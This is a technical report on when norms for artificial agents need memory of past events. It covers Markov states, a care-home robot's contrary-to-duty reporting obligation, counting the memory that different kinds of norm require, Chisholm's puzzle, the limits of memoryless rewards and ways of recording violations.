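# Memoryless rules and persistent records of norm violations in artificial agents

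## Norms, states and histories

Artificial agents such as robots, game-playing programs and software assistants are often subject to norms, which are rules about what they must, may or must not do. An agent can follow many norms by looking only at the present situation. A self-driving car, for example, can obey a red light by detecting it. Other norms depend on what has already happened. A driver who has scraped a parked car must leave a note for its owner, but one street later nothing in view shows who scraped it. Software that rebuilds its whole picture of the world at every step can obey the red light, but it will fail to leave the note unless it keeps a *record* of the scrape. A record is a persistent fact about the past that stays in the agent's description of the present until an explicit rule clears it.

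This report takes its terms for agents and the information available to them from research on planning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), and its terms for norms from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Both fields define these terms precisely.

### Agents, states and policies

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the two interact in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a *state* $s_t$, a description of the present situation, and uses it to choose an *action* $a_t$. One step later it enters a new state and receives a reward, a number whose total over time it tries to maximize. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game, a trip through a maze or a working shift. The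 *history*, or trace, at step $t$ is the full sequence so far, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$.

The standard formal setting is the *Markov decision process*, which Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) define in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, \gamma, s_0, R \rangle$. In this tuple, $S$ and $A$ are finite sets of states and actions, and $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, $s_0$ is the initial state, and $R$ is the reward function. The process is called "Markov", or *memoryless*, because given the present state and action, earlier events don't affect the probability of the next state.

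Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on the state, not as a claim that the past does not matter. The state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference for the future, and they explicitly allow it to contain memories of earlier sensations. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly describes the state as a summary of the decision-relevant information in the history. So whether a process counts as memoryless depends on what the designer put into the state.

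A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history. Under the definition in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a memoryless policy must make the same choice for any two histories that end in the same state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also allows a Markovian policy to depend on the current time step. The time step helps little with norms about the past, because a robot cannot work out what it did at step 40 from knowing that it is now at step 90.

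Designers like memoryless policies because they simplify planning. In a Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the present state, so a planner can use a table with one row per state and ignore how the agent got there. A table with one row per history would be too large to use, since with ten actions to choose from, an episode of 200 steps allows $10^{200}$ sequences of actions. But a table of states is enough only if the reward also depends on nothing before the latest step, and a penalty for breaking a norm about the past depends on earlier steps.

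A *world model* is the agent's internal description of the world and of how actions change it. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds it from two probability distributions, one for how the world changes after an action and one for what the agent then observes. The second matters because sensors show only part of the world, so the current observation is usually a poor substitute for the state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes the textbook remedy, in which the agent maintains a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The simplest design skips this and treats the latest observation as the state.

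### What a norm is

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes human norms as ways of acting and general states of affairs to which a society expects its members to conform. Some norms work like taboos, in that all that matters is not breaking them. Others, such as kindness toward children, are aspirations that a person can fulfil to varying degrees. The discussion below requires only norms that an agent either keeps or breaks.

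The most common approach in deontic logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), takes *obligation* as the starting point and defines the other basic notions from it. A *prohibition* on doing something is an obligation not to do it. A *permission* to do something is the absence of any obligation not to. A *violation* occurs when an agent does what a norm forbids or fails to do what a norm requires. Whatever is necessary is also true, but obligations can go unfulfilled, so there can be norms about what to do after a violation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday. If the promiser fails to turn up, they should apologise when the two meet on Saturday. The duty to apologise is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that comes into force because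 someone has violated another norm, so whether it applies on Saturday depends on what the promiser did on Friday.

A definition general enough to cover all of these comes from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. For them a norm is a function

$$\nu : \mathcal{H} \to \{0, 1\}$$

from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible histories to a verdict, with 0 for compliance and 1 for violation. Applied again after each step, the function gives a verdict on the latest action in the light of everything before it.

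In the simulation, agents pick apples beside a river that slowly fills with pollution, and their norms follow two templates. A prohibition names some actions and a condition that those actions must not bring about. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation names a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within the next 20 steps. The latest transition is enough to check the prohibition, but checking the obligation requires looking back as far as the trigger. The agents already have a kind of memory, because they keep a queue of triggered obligations and work through it in order.

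Whether a norm is memoryless does not depend on whether it is worded as a prohibition or an obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan remark that the distinction between the two is not fundamental, since one can restate either kind as the other. For example, "report before you hand out medicine" and "do not hand out medicine if you have failed to report" are the same norm. A norm is *history-dependent* if the same action can violate it after one history but not after another that ends in the same state.

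The simulated supermarket in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* has both memoryless and history-dependent norms. Scheutz and Little attach obligations and permissions directly to states. Their learner watches well-behaved shoppers and treats an action as obligatory in a state if it has seen no other action there. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. Norms learned this way are memoryless because they depend only on the current state. The supermarket also runs *monitors*, components that flag violations, and some of these must track more than one step. A monitor can detect walking into a wall from a single step, but it needs a record of earlier steps to detect that a shopper has stayed too far from their cart for too long.

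The same norm can depend on history under one definition of the state but not under another. Arnold and colleagues describe an example in which an agent shoplifts if it leaves a shop with a trinket it has not paid for. Payment is a past event, but the state records whether the agent has bought the trinket, so the present state is enough to detect shoplifting. Without that entry, the norm would be history-dependent, even with the same wording.

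### The care-home robot

A robot works a 200-step shift in a care home, subject to two norms. It fetches medicine from a cabinet and hands it out in patients' rooms.

- Norm 1: do not open the medicine cabinet with no nurse present.
- Norm 2: a robot that has opened the cabinet with no nurse present must report this to a nurse before handing out any medicine.

Norm 1 is memoryless. Its verdict is 1 when the robot opens the cabinet and the present state shows no nurse, and 0 otherwise. Norm 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because only a breach of norm 1 brings it into force. Its verdict at step $t$ is 1 when the robot hands out medicine at $t$, opened the cabinet with no nurse present at some earlier step $i$, and did not report to a nurse between $i$ and $t$, so the function has to search the history.

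No nurse is in view in the patients' rooms, so a robot that owes a report cannot make it there. It has to report on the way or turn back.

Suppose two robots each open the cabinet at step 40, take out identical trays and shut the door. A nurse stands beside robot A the whole time and then leaves, while robot B is alone. At step 90, both robots are at the same patient's bedside with the same tray, the cabinet is shut, no nurse is in view, and their sensor readings are identical. Norm 2 allows robot A to hand over the medicine but forbids robot B from doing so. Any rule that depends only on the observable state must treat the two robots alike, so either robot A needlessly withholds the patient's medicine or robot B breaks norm 2.

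Suppose robot B rebuilds its world model from each new observation. At step 40 the model contains a cabinet and no nurse, which together with the action "open" is enough to detect the breach of norm 1. A few steps later the model contains a closed cabinet and no evidence of the breach. Better cameras would not recover that evidence, because by step 90 the room contains no trace of the breach.

A belief state does not automatically help either, because Bayes' rule spreads probability only over the states the model distinguishes. A model built to predict where trays, doors and nurses will be need not distinguish robot A from robot B, since the same actions would make both shifts unfold in the same way from here on. The breach changes what robot B ought to do but not the physical forecast. A state can therefore be Markovian in the textbook sense and sufficient for prediction, yet lack the information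 needed to apply a norm.

Adding an entry to the state, *unreported*, fixes this. The entry becomes true when the robot opens the cabinet with no nurse present and false when it reports to a nurse, and an update rule computes its new value at each step from the old one. At the bedside the entry is false for robot A and true for robot B, so the two are no longer in the same state. The ordinary state together with all its records is called the *augmented state*. Over the augmented state, norm 2 becomes a memoryless rule that prohibits handing out medicine while *unreported* is true. In this form it fits Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's template for prohibitions. The original form did not fit their template for obligations, because its deadline is an event (the first handout) and theirs is a number of steps.

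*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach in general form. The agent uses one rule to update a compact "agent state" and a second rule to pick actions from that state alone. The second rule is memoryless, but the two rules together behave as a history-dependent policy. The paper's example is a chatbot whose next message and reward depend on the entire conversation. The chatbot keeps a short structured summary of the conversation, with entries such as the user's intent.

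The closest precedent for the care-home example is another care robot. Kasenberg and colleagues imagine one that should give care only while the patient consents. The patient signals consent or its withdrawal, each with probability 0.1 per step, and the robot has to remember the last signal. The state records only whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the patient has just consented, and whether the patient has just withdrawn consent. A planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour, to these demonstrations. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot took the wrong action in between 30% and 70% of steps. Choosing by coin toss would have been wrong in about half.

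Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, which seems only partly right. The state includes the robot's own last action, so a robot that switches actions when a signal arrives and otherwise repeats its last one would obey the norm without storing anything else. Its last action would serve as the record, though a fragile one, since a single slip would repeat until the next signal. The learner failed because of the form of the reward. The experiment attached rewards to states, and the signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so the comparison between caring and not caring is the same in all six possible states. Such a learner can only prefer always to care, prefer never to care, or be indifferent in every state. The care-home robots have no such accidental record, since their observable states match in every entry.

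Their reply to the obvious objection, that one could simply add the patient's current preference to the state, holds up better. They accept that this can be done, but argue that an agent still learning its norms does not know in advance which parts of the past will matter, and neither do its designers. Knowing that is nearly the same as knowing the norm. The care home is the easier case because someone wrote both norms down before the shift began, so a designer can work out from the text what the robot has to store. A robot that must learn its norms on the job also has to discover what to remember.

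## Deciding whether a norm needs memory

Robots A and B stood at the same bedside in the same state, yet norm 2 allowed one of them to hand over the medicine and forbade the other. A designer can test any norm by looking for a pair like this. Let $\nu(h,a)$ be the verdict on taking action $a$ after history $h$. The designer looks for an action $a$ and two histories $h$ and $h'$, ending in the same state, for which

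$$\nu(h,a) \neq \nu(h',a).$$

A norm is history-dependent if it gives different verdicts on the same action $a$ after two histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in the same state $s$. Any memoryless rule $f(s,a)$ returns the same value after both histories, so it is wrong about one of them. If no such pair of histories exists, the verdict depends only on the state and action, and a designer can list the verdicts in a table with one entry per state and action. The norm is then memoryless even if its wording mentions the past.

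The proof's conclusion also holds for randomised policies. Suppose a memoryless policy hands out the medicine at the bedside with probability $p$. After robot B's history it breaks norm 2 with probability $p$, and after robot A's history it wrongly withholds the medicine with probability $1-p$. The two error rates add up to 1 for any $p$. A small $p$ only delays the breach, because a robot that stays at the bedside makes the random choice again at every step. With $p = 0.05$, robot B breaks the norm within 20 steps with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, while robot A's patient waits 20 steps on average.

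Having every robot report to a nurse before handing out medicine, whether or not it has done anything wrong, doesn't work either, because a report also leaves no trace. The robot is beside the nurse with its tray both before and after reporting. A deterministic memoryless policy that reports in this state will therefore keep reporting until the shift ends. A policy that reports with probability $q$ and otherwise walks on can leave, but with probability $1-q$ it leaves without having reported at all. It makes $q/(1-q)$ reports per trip on average, so reducing the failure rate to 1% takes an average of 99 reports, or about half of a 200-step shift.

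Even when the test shows that a norm needs memory, an agent can sometimes obey the norm without it by avoiding the histories that make memory necessary. A robot that never opens the cabinet alone never owes a report, so it obeys both norms without remembering anything. Norm 2 still matters because breaches happen anyway, for example when a nurse steps out just as the door opens.

### Counting what the agent has to remember

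At step 60 both robots are in the corridor with nobody to give medicine to, so every action available to either of them gets the same verdict under norm 2. But each robot must retain what distinguishes its history from the other's until it reaches the bedside. A designer therefore has to compare continuations (sequences of further steps), not just single actions, to find out how much an agent must remember. Two histories that end in the same state belong in one group if every continuation receives the same verdicts after both. The agent can forget everything about its history except which group it belongs to.

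This idea underlies the Myhill–Nerode theorem about automata, which are machines with finitely many internal states that read a sequence one step at a time. The groups become the internal states of the minimal automaton, which *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) describes as the most space-efficient deterministic automaton for its task.

Norm 2 divides histories into two groups, those with an unattended opening and no report since, and all the rest. At least two groups are needed because handing out medicine next gets a different verdict in each. Later verdicts depend only on whether a report is outstanding and on what happens from then on, so no further groups are needed and one bit of memory is enough.

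The count depends on how the norm is worded. In the version of norm 2 used here, one report covers every earlier breach. If each opening needed its own report, one report would clear a robot with one outstanding opening but not a robot with two, so the two robots would belong in different groups. There would then be a group for each number of outstanding openings (0, 1, 2 and so on), and no fixed number of bits would be enough for an episode of unlimited length.

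A designer who starts with too many distinctions can merge them mechanically. For example, a robot might distinguish four situations: never breached, one breach unreported, two breaches unreported, and all breaches reported. The designer first groups situations in which norm 2 gives the same verdict on every next action. This pairs "never breached" with "all reported", and "one unreported" with "two unreported". The designer then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same step, and repeats this until no group splits. In this example no group needs splitting, so the four situations reduce to two.

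Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, apply this kind of refinement to reinforcement-learning problems in which each visible move shuffles a hidden mode in a fixed way. Their procedure keeps two modes in the same group only if they give the same reward for every action and lead to the same groups afterwards. On one test problem it reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward or optimal value. They also prove that an agent that knows its starting group needs only as many memory symbols as there are groups at the observation with the most groups, because it can reuse the symbols at other observations. However, the groups can't always be discovered from logs, because two problems with different groups can produce identical logs if the logged agent never tries the action that would tell them apart. In the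 care home, logs of shifts without a breach would contain no evidence of norm 2.

Obeying a norm can take less memory than judging compliance with it. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, study games in which one player must prevent anything bad from ever happening while an opponent controls some of the moves. They group histories by the continuations that are still allowed, and prove that the memory a winning strategy needs in the worst game is the size of the largest collection of groups in which no group's allowed continuations include all of another's. For norm 2 that number is 1, because whatever is safe for a robot that owes a report is also safe for a robot that does not. A robot can win without memory by never handing out medicine. Norm 2 alone therefore doesn't require memory, but a robot needs the bit to obey norm 2 and still get medicine to the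 patients who should have it.

Merging groups is computationally easy, but finding the smallest memory for a strategy may be hard. *Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022) reports that, for one notion of memory, deciding whether $k$ memory states are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

### What each kind of norm has to retain

Researchers who check business processes against regulations classify obligations by when they must be met. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) represents an obligation by a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. Once triggered, an *achievement* obligation requires the requirement to hold at least once before the deadline, while a *maintenance* obligation requires it to hold throughout. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) contrasts both with *punctual* obligations, which hold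 at a single point in time. The table below applies the counting method to these and several other common norms, assuming that the state itself shows nothing about the relevant past.

| Kind of norm | Example | What the agent must retain | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary duty | Do not open the cabinet with no nurse present | Nothing | 1 |
| Duty with an event as its deadline | Pass on a patient's request before leaving the ward | Whether a request is waiting | 2 |
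| Duty with a deadline of $d$ steps | Pass on the request within $d$ steps | Steps left, or that nothing is due | $d+1$ |
| Duty maintained until an event | After visiting an infectious patient, stay out of the kitchen until disinfected | Whether the duty is in force | 2 |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Norm 2 | Whether a breach is unreported | 2 |
| Once-only permission | One sleeping tablet per shift for each of $n$ patients | Which patients have had theirs | $2^n$ |
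| Quota | At most $n$ cabinet openings per shift | Openings so far, counted up to $n$ | $n+1$ |
| Escalating penalty | $k$ levels, from a warning to removal from service | Earlier offences, counted up to $k-1$ | $k$ |
| Conflict of interest | Read the files of only one of $k$ rival firms | Which firm's files, if any, or that it was several | $k+2$ |

The entry for numerical deadlines depends on what happens after a missed deadline or a second trigger. The river cleaner with 20 steps to act needs 21 groups, provided that a missed duty lapses and that a second trigger while the duty is pending starts no second duty. A duty that stays in force after its violation, which *Semi-automated checking* calls *perdurant*, needs one more group, for "overdue". An agent can fulfil a *preemptive* duty before it comes into force. Under the definition in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business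 Processes* (2014), an agent violates a preemptive obligation only if the requirement held at no point up to the end of the interval. The agent therefore has to remember early fulfilment even before any trigger has occurred. Norm 2 is not preemptive, because Monday's report cannot cover Tuesday's breach.

*Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, describes a robot waiter that must serve each guest exactly one snack and one drink, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The waiter has no memory of whom it has served, so without further help it learns to bring things to whichever guest is nearest. The alcohol rule needs no memory if a sensor can estimate age. The once-only rule needs two bits per guest, which for ten guests makes $2^{20}$ groups, or about a million. In the paper's other example, a water tank's valve must stay closed for at least three steps before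 it can reopen, so the controller must count up to three.

Time matters for quotas too. A limit per shift needs only a count, but a limit of $n$ in any 24 hours needs the times of the last $n$ uses, because each use drops out of the window separately. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every 8 hours.

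When penalties escalate, the yes-or-no verdict may well be memoryless, because the third unattended opening is a violation for the same reason as the first. Only the size of the penalty depends on history. The two-histories test still works if $\nu$ returns the penalty instead of 0 or 1.

The last row is the Chinese Wall policy from finance and consulting. An adviser may start with any client but, after reading one firm's confidential files, may not read a competitor's. With two firms, this is the smallest example in which Colcombet and colleagues find that a player needs memory. The opponent chooses $a$ or $b$, then the player must choose one too, and the player loses if both letters occur. An agent under a quota can avoid violations without memory by never using the quota. But if someone else picks an assistant's first client and the assistant must then take on a client's work, it has to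 remember who the first client was.

### Contrary-to-duty obligations and Chisholm's puzzle

Contrary-to-duty obligations take up one modest row of the table, but they have troubled deontic logic since Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about them in 1963. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has an office version. A manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it. Now suppose she does not review it. The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But with $r$ for reviewing, $s$ for submitting and $O$ for "it ought to be that", a natural translation is

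$$O\,r, \qquad O(r \to s), \qquad \neg r \to O\,\neg s, \qquad \neg r.$$

The first two formulas yield $O\,s$ and the last two yield $O\,\neg s$, a conflict that standard deontic logic rules out. Translating both conditionals the same way avoids the conflict, but then one of the four statements follows from another.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the problem to the standard definition, on which something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. A manager who has skipped the review is no longer in an ideal world, and nothing she does afterwards can return her to one. The logic needs to rank violations by how bad they are, so that a breach followed by the proper repair ranks above a breach without it. Adding up penalties is one way to produce this ranking. As *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out, breaking both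 the original duty and the duty to repair then carries a larger total penalty than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designer picks.

A single flat penalty is not enough when a norm also specifies what an agent should do if it violates the norm. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes an agent with three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that ought to do $a$ and, failing that, ought to do $b$. The reasoning module derives that if $a$ is obligatory and only one action is possible, both $b$ and $c$ are forbidden. The agent gets the same punishment for either, so it has no reason to prefer $b$ to $c$.

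Giving each duty a date resolves some versions of the puzzle, since a duty that held on Monday need not conflict with one that holds on Tuesday. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that dates do not help with a version about dogs and warning signs. In that version, three duties apply at the same moment: there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.

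The timeless version needs no memory, because the agent can see the dog. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order next. The agent can see that the cabinet is not full for as long as the violation matters. A contrary-to-duty obligation needs memory only when the evidence of the violation disappears while the obligation still holds, as in norm 2.

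The duty must also be triggered by the violation, not just the act. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, discusses a fictional privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses a collector who destroys the data before looking at it. A rule such as "if you have collected data, destroy it" would apply to lawful collectors as well. In the care home, a robot that remembered only that it had opened the cabinet could not tell whether it owed a report.

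Governatori's example also shows that repairing a violation does not make it permitted. Under the same legislation, only someone with permission to collect personal information may collect medical information. A collector who gathers both without a court order and then destroys the personal data has made up for collecting the personal data. Collecting the medical information remains an offence, because the collector never had permission to collect personal information. If an auditor at the end of the shift treats a repaired breach differently from a clean record, norm 2 needs a third group for "breached and reported".

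An agent may also have to keep track of violations by others, if its own duties depend on them. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites Article 36 of the EU's AI Act, under which an authority that finds a certification body failing in its duties must restrict, suspend or withdraw that body's designation.

### The answer depends on the state description

Suppose the care home fits the cabinet with a warning light that comes on at every unattended opening, and a nurse switches it off after hearing the report. If the robot's state includes the light, norm 2 becomes memoryless with no change to its text. This works only if the robot can read the light from the bedside, say over a wireless link. If it can see the light only from the corridor, it still can't tell the two histories apart at the bedside, where it has to choose.

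Adding a little information to the state is often enough to make a rule memoryless. In an example from Thiébaux and colleagues, an agent earns a reward only the first time a condition becomes true. One extra bit, recording whether the condition has already been true, makes the reward memoryless. The missing information does not have to concern the outside world. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) consider a prohibition on passing through London while travelling between two other cities. Being in London is otherwise allowed, so the state must include the agent's current task as well as its location to show whether the agent is violating the prohibition.

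A designer could make every norm memoryless by including the entire history in the state, but this would require an impossibly large table. The test applies to the state the policy receives, not the fuller state inside a simulator.

### What a memoryless reward cannot express

A second limit, from reinforcement learning, concerns the reward rather than the policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through a reward that depends only on the latest step. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that no memoryless reward can convey certain tasks in certain environments.

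One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. This norm fails the two-histories test because an agent can reach the same square from the left or from below, and the right next move depends on which way it came. Adding the last move to the state would fix this.

Another example has nothing to do with the past. An agent with two states and two actions must use each action in exactly one state. Let $V_{ij}$ be the value of doing action $i$ in the first state and $j$ in the second. If the actions do not affect which state comes next, each value is a sum of one term per state, so

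$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

The two acceptable policies on the left cannot both have a higher value than the two unacceptable ones on the right, even though each acceptable policy is memoryless and easy to carry out. The reward fails because it scores each choice separately, while the task depends on how the choices combine.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting of their small test environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Their theorem is sometimes overstated, as when Abel and Ho (2026) state in an informal summary in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that every finite environment contains an inexpressible set. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because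 a designer can reward the acceptable actions there.

Later work shows that which tasks a reward can express depends heavily on what counts as expressing a task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. But these policies are functions from states to actions, so the result helps with norm 2 only once the state contains the missing bit.

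Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any deterministic memoryless policy, there is a memoryless reward that makes it optimal. But if the reward must also rank all the imperfect policies correctly, no memoryless reward works for most tasks with several objectives, including "first minimise violations, then do the job as well as possible". This is consistent with a result that Neufeld takes from earlier work, that a large enough weight on violations makes every optimal policy norm-abiding whenever a norm-abiding policy exists, because that result concerns only the optimum. Skalse and Abate care about the rest of the ranking because learners in complex environments seldom reach the optimum, which seems the more realistic worry for a robot still in training.

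The reply that bears most directly on norm 2 is by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences over histories that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. A reward that can look at the whole history then always exists: pay the agent, at each step, the change in the utility of its history. Computing it may require complete memory. A memoryless reward exists only if the preferences satisfy one more axiom. It implies that for any step $t$ and any two continuations $A$ and $B$,

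$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1,$$

where $t \cdot A$ is the history in which $t$ comes first and $A$ follows. An earlier step can shrink the preference between two continuations or wipe it out, but it can never reverse it. Norm 2 requires a reversal. Let $A$ be handing over the medicine at the bedside and $B$ holding it back. Normally $A$ is better, and after an unattended opening $B$ is better, so no memoryless reward over the bare state can express the norm, whatever the discount. With the entry *unreported* in the state, the two preferences are about different continuations, and the conflict with the axiom is gone.

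## Choosing what to record and where to keep it

A robot needs to store only the bit *unreported* to obey norm 2 as written. But a nurse who hears the report may ask when the robot opened the cabinet or which cabinet it opened, and the bit doesn't record either. The bit is also hard to correct if it turns out that there was no breach. Designers who expect such questions have to store more and decide who may read and write the record.

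### How much detail to keep

The wording of the norm determines the smallest sufficient record, which may be a bit, a count or a countdown. A monitor that watches several robots must also store which of them opened the cabinet.

Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, define a much fuller record for social simulations, in which agents react to each other's violations. They write

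$$\mathrm{Viol}_{i,a,t_b,t_v}(\varphi)$$

for "agent $a$ violated norm $i$ at time $t_v$ by bringing about $\varphi$, which has counted as a violation since $t_b$". If the agent failed to do something it should have done, $t_b$ is the time at which the duty began.

The indices fix problems with simpler records. A single violation mark for the whole world cannot register a second offence. Labelling the mark with the norm separates littering from trespassing, but only the time $t_v$ separates two acts of littering. In Mellema and Dignum's example, one norm forbids littering in a plaza, and another requires the litterer to pick up the rubbish before leaving or pay a fine. Each can thrown creates a new violation and activates the clean-up duty again. A third norm requires bystanders to call out the litterer, which they can do only if the record names the culprit.

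Including such detail in the state from which the policy picks actions multiplies the number of possible states. In a 200-step shift, the step of the last unattended opening can take 201 values, counting "never", while norm 2 distinguishes only two situations. Fields that don't affect what the robot may do next belong in a store that the policy does not read.

### Events and verdicts

Robot B's record could contain a description of an event, such as "cabinet opened alone at step 40", or a verdict on that event, such as "norm 1 violated".

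Deontic logic has a long tradition of working with verdicts. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity and a single constant $s$. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with $\Box$ for "necessarily",

$$O\,p \;=_{\mathrm{df}}\; \Box(\neg p \to s).$$

So $p$ is obligatory if its failure necessarily implies $s$. Anderson first read $s$ as something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction", and another reading is "someone has violated a norm". Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, restates the idea for actions by saying that an action is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction. An extra axiom, $\neg\Box s$, guarantees that $s$ can be avoided.

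Philosophers dispute whether this reduction explains what an obligation is. If $s$ means that someone has violated a norm, the definition looks circular, because the idea of a violation already contains the idea of an obligation. If $s$ means liability to punishment, the definition fits badly with duties whose breach nobody has a right to punish. Neither objection matters much to an engineer, because the reduction turns "ought" into a question about whether a certain fact holds, which software can record.

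Problems arise when the fact that a violation occurred has to persist. Meyer's *Deontic Dynamic Logic* revisits a 1988 logic that applies Anderson's idea to actions. An action $\alpha$ is forbidden, written $F\alpha = [\alpha]V$, if a violation constant $V$ holds after every way of performing it. Suppose $V$ is a latch that stays true for the rest of the shift once robot B has opened the cabinet alone. Then $V$ holds after everything robot B does, so it is forbidden to pour a glass of water or even to report. Suppose instead that $V$ is true only at the moment of the breach. Then opening the cabinet alone and shutting it again is a permitted sequence, because $V$ is false at the end. In Meyer's example, killing the president and then opening a door is permitted if opening the door is permitted after the killing.

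Meyer describes a repair that gives each norm its own violation constant and looks at how an action changes it. Let $V_1$ mean that robot B has an unreported breach of norm 1. Opening the cabinet alone makes $V_1$ true, which is a deterioration. Reporting the breach makes $V_1$ false again, which is an improvement. Pouring water leaves $V_1$ unchanged, so the act is indifferent. Handing out medicine also leaves $V_1$ unchanged, but it is wrong because it makes $V_2$ true.

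So a designer can make verdicts work as records, but storing only the verdict discards the grounds for it. Searle's *Constitutive Rules* draws a related distinction between *brute facts*, which can exist without any institution, and *institutional facts*, which need a system of rules. For example, it is a brute fact that a door is open and an institutional fact that someone has violated a norm.

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues build this distinction into a programming language in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. In their railway example, a "counts-as" rule turns the brute fact that a passenger is on the platform without a ticket into the institutional fact of a violation. A sanction rule then turns the violation into a new brute fact, a fine of 10 euros. After every action, the program discards the old violations and recomputes them from the brute facts. If the passenger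 buys a ticket on the platform, the violation disappears at the next step, but the fine remains. A second 10-euro fine would not be recorded separately, because the brute facts form a set that already contains that fine.

The same program would lose robot B's breach, because the rule "an open cabinet with no nurse present counts as a violation of norm 1" gives a violation only while the door is open. To preserve the violation, the designer has to make opening the cabinet leave a lasting brute fact, "opened alone at step 40", and write the counts-as rule about that fact. The program then never stores the verdict but can derive it at any step.

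### When an exception comes to light

Suppose both norms permit an opening if a nurse authorised it in advance. Robot B opens the cabinet alone at step 40 and has no information about any authorisation. At step 60 the ward computer sends a message that the night nurse had authorised one opening of cabinet 2 between steps 30 and 50.

A robot that stored the event can reapply norm 1 with the authorisation included and find no violation, so it hands over the medicine at step 90. A robot that stored only "norm 1 violated" cannot tell whether the authorisation applies, because the violation might have happened at step 10 or at another cabinet. It can keep the verdict and turn back to make a needless report, or drop the verdict and perhaps break norm 2.

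A correction can also reveal a violation where there seemed to be none. Robot A opened the cabinet beside someone in a nurse's uniform, who might turn out to be a visitor in a costume. If robot A records only the violations it detects, it will have no record of this opening to reassess. It should therefore record every opening, including those that seemed innocent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) allows for reasons that defeat a norm and further reasons that reinstate it. The night nurse's authorisation would defeat norm 1, and news that the hospital had suspended the night nurse a week earlier would reinstate it. Each would change the verdict without changing the description of the event.

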